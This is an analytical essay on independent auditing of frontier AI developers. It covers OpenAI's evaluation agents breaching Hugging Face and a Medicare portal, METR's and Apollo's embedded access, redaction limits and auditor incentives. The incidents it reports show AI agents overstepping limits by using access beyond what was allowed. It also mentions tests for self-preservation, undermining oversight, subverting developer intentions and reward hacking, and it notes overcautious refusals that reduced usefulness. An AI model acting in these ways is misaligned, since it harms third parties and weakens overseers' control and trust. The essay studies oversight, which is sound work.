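Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, told the public about it five days before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), drawing on OpenAI's conference talk, recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

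The safety case sketched earlier would have failed at every step. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. The company already monitored many of its training runs by reading the models' reasoning, but it did not monitor these evaluations. When an alert reached staff in June, they let the run continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate itself, after the fact, but if it is roughly right, the most useful safeguard missing from these evaluations was one OpenAI already used elsewhere. An auditor who asked which runs had no monitoring could have found the gap in advance.

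It is less clear that an independent person on call on 27 June would have decided differently. OpenAI attributes its slow response to poor escalation, since the leaders handling the July incident did not know what the other team had seen in May. California's attorney general blames the company's priorities. ITPro reports that his lawsuit alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Both explanations could be true, but the attorney general's remains an allegation.

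OpenAI later brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which helped to validate its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, which published their own analysis. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May observations, the June alert and everything OpenAI did after 13 July. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of who at the company knew what, and when.

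### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI did not notice at the time. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during the search that followed the Hugging Face breach.

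OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email, so the government was slow too. Still, OpenAI had taken nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it.

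OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and that the company was trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). He also supported a legal duty to report. By then OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This was a clear improvement, but it is a single case from a period when the company was under intense scrutiny.

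The Medicare case is also some of the best evidence in favour of self-verification. In the documents the government released, Services Australia's response begins with OpenAI's email. Without the company's own search, the breach might have stayed unknown. OpenAI's admission is easy to believe because it harmed the company.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. Orr may be right, but the committee had no transcripts of its own to check. To verify his answer, it would have needed someone independent to examine how Anthropic had searched and what the search could have missed.

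### Rivals as auditors

Another developer has the expertise and computing power that many outside evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. Both published the results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but were easier to talk out of their safeguards than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether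 they invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced errors but made them less useful.

Each company found weaknesses in the other's models, and Anthropic published a result that favoured a competitor. A rival brings different tests and has no reason to protect the product, but it has a commercial reason to make the product look bad, or to test it leniently if its own model will be tested next. It may also get better performance from the models it knows best, which makes comparisons unreliable.

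Access is a bigger obstacle. To discover the problems at OpenAI in 2026, an auditor would have needed access to training logs, security arrangements and unreleased models, all of which are what a developer most wants to hide from competitors. The 2025 exercise covered only models already available to the public.

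## What access and capacity do independent evaluators have today?

By the end of 2026, independent evaluators had agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, where they see far more than a customer can. But the evaluators' teams are small, and the developers still choose who evaluates them, limit what the evaluators see, and can withhold part of what the evaluators write.

### The evaluators and their money

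A few non-profits do much of the independent evaluation of frontier models. The most prominent is METR, in Berkeley, California, which measures what models can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. METR also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so governments and companies draw on some of the same expertise.

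The other non-profits are more specialised. Apollo Research studies whether models might secretly work against their developers, and Redwood Research looks for ways to control a model that nobody can fully trust. Transluce builds tools to examine how models behave. SecureBio covers biological and chemical weapons.

Businesses have also entered the field. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended.

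These organisations have little money compared with the companies they examine. METR sought about $5 million for each of its 2026 workstreams, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). One of these is risk assessment, in which METR planned to examine each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into reports on the industry. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $5 million would pay for at most five audits at the second of their four assurance levels, or one or two at the third.

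The developers employ thousands of people and deal in much larger sums. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was preparing a stock market debut that could be the biggest ever. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. That is at least a thousand times the budget of one METR workstream. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

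Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If they spread it evenly, each would spend at least $200 million a year, 40 times what METR sought for a workstream. The money could train many more evaluators than donations have, but half of it would come from a company under evaluation, and an expected investment is less certain than a budget. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

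### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. The negotiations that followed were difficult. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Those secrets can also be important to a risk assessment. A new training method, for instance, may give a company its main advantage over rivals and also make its next model dangerous.

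Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, setting out three tiers of access:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
- At the third, they have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

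METR is at the third tier. Six of its employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

The METR team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (how Anthropic designs the networks). Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. The team also cannot share its work with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

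Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these include customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture. METR may publicly object to removals it considers excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

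SecureBio, which is at the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Until then, SecureBio needs permission to publish an unfavourable review. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report, but readers can't tell from published reviews how Anthropic would treat one it disliked.

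Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the developer understand about the developer's systems. It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but calls the comparison imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot refuse its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

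### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

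The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing.

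On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of "embedded assessments". The work focuses on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and on the safeguards around them at those stages. Each assessor has its own project and gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for it.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Developers' safety claims are rarely this specific. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make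 structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify.

The third claim will be especially hard to check because it is a claim that something has never happened. Apollo could disprove it using the records that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but could confirm it from those records only if the monitors catch nearly everything. Apollo would therefore also need to search a lot of unflagged activity and know which activity was never recorded.

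METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, which can also teach it to cheat. METR can test versions of the model saved during the run, read records of what they did and set its own priorities within the run. It has also provisionally agreed to examine OpenAI's monitoring again.

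Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. It will publish some findings but work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work is useful, but an adviser who helps fix a model is in a poor position to judge it independently afterwards.

The table compares the terms for the teams whose arrangements are best documented.

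| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2026 | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Two people for three weeks |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use, apart from the excluded categories | In the first stage, selected models, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | Internal code and documentation |
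| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Some technical staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess | A broad summary |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Sensitive information; the evaluators could not disclose the cuts |

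Apollo's rules on conversations with staff are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistaken recollections. But Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can continue a conversation with any employee who isn't on the approved list, so an employee who knows of a problem that managers have ignored can't safely approach Apollo. In October, METR had asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately.

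### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many AI safety researchers say OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She values interviews because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked.

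OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

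The critics are right about the promise, because no employee works under these conditions. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible because the accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. He also thinks OpenAI appears to be backing away from Altman's stronger commitment, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do.

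A narrow project lets an evaluator spend four months studying one training run closely, and Apollo's four claims are easier to judge than a general impression of OpenAI's safety. But a project with limits set in advance is unlikely to uncover a problem that the company hasn't noticed. If OpenAI had asked an evaluator in June to study a particular training run, the evaluator might have done excellent work without learning of the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator who could read internal messages and move freely around the company would have been more likely to find out about it.

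OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October made the dispute more bitter. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that auditors need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job" and accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's pledge.

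OpenAI says the programme has just begun and will grow. That answers the charge of retreat, but neither this statement nor Korbak's criticism establishes why OpenAI dismissed the three. The dismissals may be unrelated to the evaluators, though Korbak's former role makes it natural to suspect a connection. Whatever the reason, staff may become more cautious about helping outsiders.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

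METR's best-documented work inside a developer is its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than safeguards. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and was separate from the embedded programme, though the two overlapped by two weeks. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

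Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, headcounts, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Mowshowitz quotes these details from METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

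METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

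METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it is much less sure of that share than of the acceleration itself. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, and METR found some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

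The acceleration estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Since the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at ordinary work.

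The unreleased models made a large difference to the result. METR had data on three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that a single model had caused a jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. An outside evaluator with access only to the public models could not have tested that argument properly.

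Anthropic had published its own estimates of the speedup, 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it added newer, unreleased models. The Opus figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with both others. The three figures differ in what they estimate and in the models they cover, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 does not measure how much Anthropic sped up over the autumn.

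### What METR found in the private risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August Risk Report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

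METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this, so the review is some of the strongest evidence that deep access is useful.

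In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its case on automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access afterwards, so public criticism has not yet ended that access. However, METR acknowledges that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies.

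### How far readers can check METR

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but all it could disclose about the removals was that Anthropic had made them and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed evidence including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

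Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing the evidence could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge whether each cut was necessary. McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

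Before the report appeared, Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. In this case, even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence. Other specialists might have interpreted it differently, but they will not be able to examine it.

The October terms for METR's embedded team should be better, since they limit redactions to narrow categories and let METR dispute individual redactions. How much better depends on how those categories are worded, because Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and much of the missing evidence concerned training.

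Anthropic also controlled the scope. According to Bot Mutiny, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving capabilities and safety work before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have found nothing troubling, but without it the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of that division.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, a possible conflict of interest. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Cases like this will be hard to avoid while developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists.

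### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people are too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he welcomes the access but points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents, incident reports and test results that employee-level access brings. In security audits of large environments, he says, he has seen small teams find real problems only in the areas they had time to reach.

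If an audit means a judgement on the whole company, he is almost certainly right. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for one kind of misconduct. Six people can't read more than a tiny fraction of those. Random samples would show them the common problems but probably not a rare and serious one. They also have to examine security, training and management, each of which could occupy a separate team.

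A small team can still answer an important question well. METR's study of acceleration took about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, six people could complete around ten such studies a year if they did nothing else. With ten good answers a year, the public would know much more about Anthropic than it did in 2025, provided the team could choose the questions.

The estimate leaves out the help METR received. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject, met frequently with METR's team and spent a lot of time collecting data and giving feedback. Without them, METR would have needed more people or more time. A developer could obstruct a small team by answering its questions slowly, without refusing any requests.

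AI can make up for some of the shortage of people. METR used the free tokens it received from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, and an embedded team could use models to search far more records than it could read. But the models would presumably often be the developer's own, which is fine for adding up spending on computing power but a weakness if the auditor is investigating whether those same models behave deceptively.

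More staff would not make the tests more reliable. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so evaluators have to spend some of their limited time developing them.

Krell wants Anthropic to embed more evaluators as its models become more capable. Confidentiality prevents METR's team at Anthropic from sharing what it learns with METR colleagues outside the team, including those working at OpenAI. Each developer therefore needs its own team, which increases the total number of evaluators required. Confidentiality also makes it hard for evaluators to compare how two companies handled the same danger.

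## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Who chooses and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories when the factories no longer picked or paid them, and the same audit firms reported differently under the two arrangements. Frontier AI has too few developers and auditors to copy the Indian scheme exactly. AI evaluators also still need a developer's permission to see anything private, a problem the Indian scheme didn't have to solve.

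### How the audited company biases the audit

The bias can begin when the company picks its auditor. Suppose five honest auditors would judge the same evidence slightly differently. A developer that knows their records can hire the most lenient one and get a favourable report without anyone lying. The other four will notice who got the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that an audit firm in such a market has a reason to build a reputation for leniency. The firm also has a reason to cut corners, because careful measurement is a wasted expense if the client only wants a pass.

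An auditor also hopes for repeat business. A contract can ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider such a ban important but insufficient. An auditor can be biased without being corrupt. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

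An auditor that also advises a developer risks losing both contracts if its audit report is unfavorable, and the advisory work may be worth more than the audit. The client can also control what outsiders learn. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how HireVue, a maker of hiring software, hired a consultancy to audit its product and then managed the publication of the results, which led to conflicting reports of what the audit had found.

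Individual auditors also have conflicts of interest. Many frontier AI specialists hold shares in developers. A critical report could lower the value of those shares, and the specialists may be unable to sell them quickly while the company is private. Others may hope to work for the developer. METR disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job at Anthropic, but an auditor who only hopes for a job has no offer to disclose.

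An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access so far, but an evaluator can't count on that, and it may also lose its informal sources. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to engage with third parties, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed him because of how he communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

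### What a false pass is worth

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years only if it passes the company. Failing the company would therefore cost the auditor $1 million in profit.

Now suppose the company deserves to fail. If the auditor passes it anyway, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and a regulator fines the auditor $745,000. Scholl reports in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of that size. The expected penalty is 5% of $745,000, or about $37,000, and the auditor stands to gain about 27 times that amount.

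A regulator could also withdraw the auditor's accreditation, which would cost it every client. Let V be the value of one renewed contract, n the number of clients, F the fine and p the chance of discovery. An auditor that cares only about money gains from a false pass whenever

V > p × (nV + F).

With ten equally valuable clients, a chance of discovery above about 9% is enough to deter the auditor. With three, it has to be above about 27%. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers will probably have closer to three clients than ten, so it depends more on each of them and has less to lose if caught.

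Real auditors care about their reputations and safety, and many would refuse to pass a system that should fail, whatever they were paid. But most audit judgements are less clear-cut, and an auditor can favour the client on a close question without deciding to cheat.

### Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the firm earned millions from the consulting and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Their account is brief, and motives are hard to prove, but Andersen clearly risked losing its consulting income as well as its audit fee if it confronted Enron.

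Andersen's other customers left after the scandal, so the firm did eventually suffer for its damaged reputation, but too late to help Enron's employees and investors. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because they fear leaving too few in the market. A government with only three or four competent AI auditors would have the same difficulty, and the auditors would know that it was reluctant to shut them down.

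Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten them, while they would have lost market share immediately if they had refused the business.

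Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this explanation. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged bundled debt more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the money involved.

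After both scandals, reformers restricted the extra services that auditors and rating agencies could sell. In 2008, New York's attorney general also got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. But clients still chose their own auditors and rating agencies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

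These cases are notorious because they went badly, so they can't show how often client-paid audits fail. Companies choose and pay their auditors in most of finance and much product testing, usually without disaster. Measuring the bias requires checking the auditors' work against the truth.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the ordinary rules, the plant hires and pays the auditor. Plants that reported a payment had spent about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the measurements should have cost, which suggests that some auditors didn't take all the measurements.

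Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system in two industrial regions. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants, and they randomly put about half into a new scheme for the 2009 and 2010 audits. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
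- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the ordinary rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The ordinary auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but in the back-checks, 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

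The new scheme cut false passes by about 80%, leaving roughly one reading in 20 falsely reported as compliant. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Those firms were less likely to report compliance when the scheme assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the result comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers think those readings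 were genuine, but the evidence on how much pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that reporting became more truthful.

The experiment tested the four parts only as a package. The researchers argue that each would be weaker alone. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor, and back-checks would do less if lenient auditors still got more work. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise it.

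### What carries over to frontier AI

The result most likely to carry over to frontier AI is that the same auditor behaves differently when the client no longer chooses or pays it, since this doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. The size of the effect may differ, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's auditors competed to sell cheap reports, while METR and Apollo Research have public reputations and a mission, so their bias may well be much smaller. Nobody has measured false passes in frontier AI audits.

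Back-checks are harder in AI because two evaluators may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, whereas two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A second evaluator could still rerun a random sample of tests, reread a sample of logs, or check whether interviews took place. These checks would catch invented or careless work, but not a lenient judgement about what the evidence means.

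A lottery also works less well in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If frontier AI has only three qualified auditors for some task, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite and will probably be assigned the same auditor again soon. For biological weapons, there may be only one or two suitable specialists. The main benefit of a lottery may be that it would still stop a developer from rejecting an auditor after a bad report.

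The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator had the legal power to enforce audits. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though about three in ten plants still submitted none in a typical year. The regulator also acted on violations, and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. If a central fund paid auditors as Gujarat did but lacked its legal powers, a frontier developer could refuse to let them in.

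### Taking the choice away from developers

Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Koivula and Tlaie propose a central fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The lower figure is twice what METR sought for one of its 2026 workstreams.

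However, the industry would still be paying. If the fund's assessors proved too strict, companies could stop contributing or press the non-profit to approve more lenient ones. Koivula and Tlaie even suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund. But no single developer could dismiss an auditor over a bad report, and the threat of dismissal is the pressure that matters most in an individual audit. Developers would still share an interest in easy standards, so someone outside the industry would need to set the standards.

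A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their money. Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for a substantial expansion of auditing. However, a levy would need a law, and money alone doesn't give auditors access. The same law should therefore require companies to admit auditors.

A public body could also appoint the auditors, whoever pays them. The political danger is that officials could send a friendly auditor to a company they favour and a hostile one to a company they dislike. A lottery among accredited auditors would leave them little room to do so. Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the competition meant to make private auditors improve. It would end competition for clients, but by his own account that competition rewards speed and low cost. Auditors could compete on accuracy instead, as Gujarat's did for their bonus, provided the public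 body can tell which auditors are accurate. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) goes further and proposes that the government examine developers itself, with private verifiers only as a possible supplement.

### Rules for auditors that developers still choose

Mandatory rotation makes a company change auditors after a fixed period. Britain already requires it for listed companies, and Koivula and Tlaie want it for AI. In the earlier illustration, limiting the auditor to three more years instead of five would cut the value of renewal from $1 million to $600,000. The next auditor might also discover a false pass.

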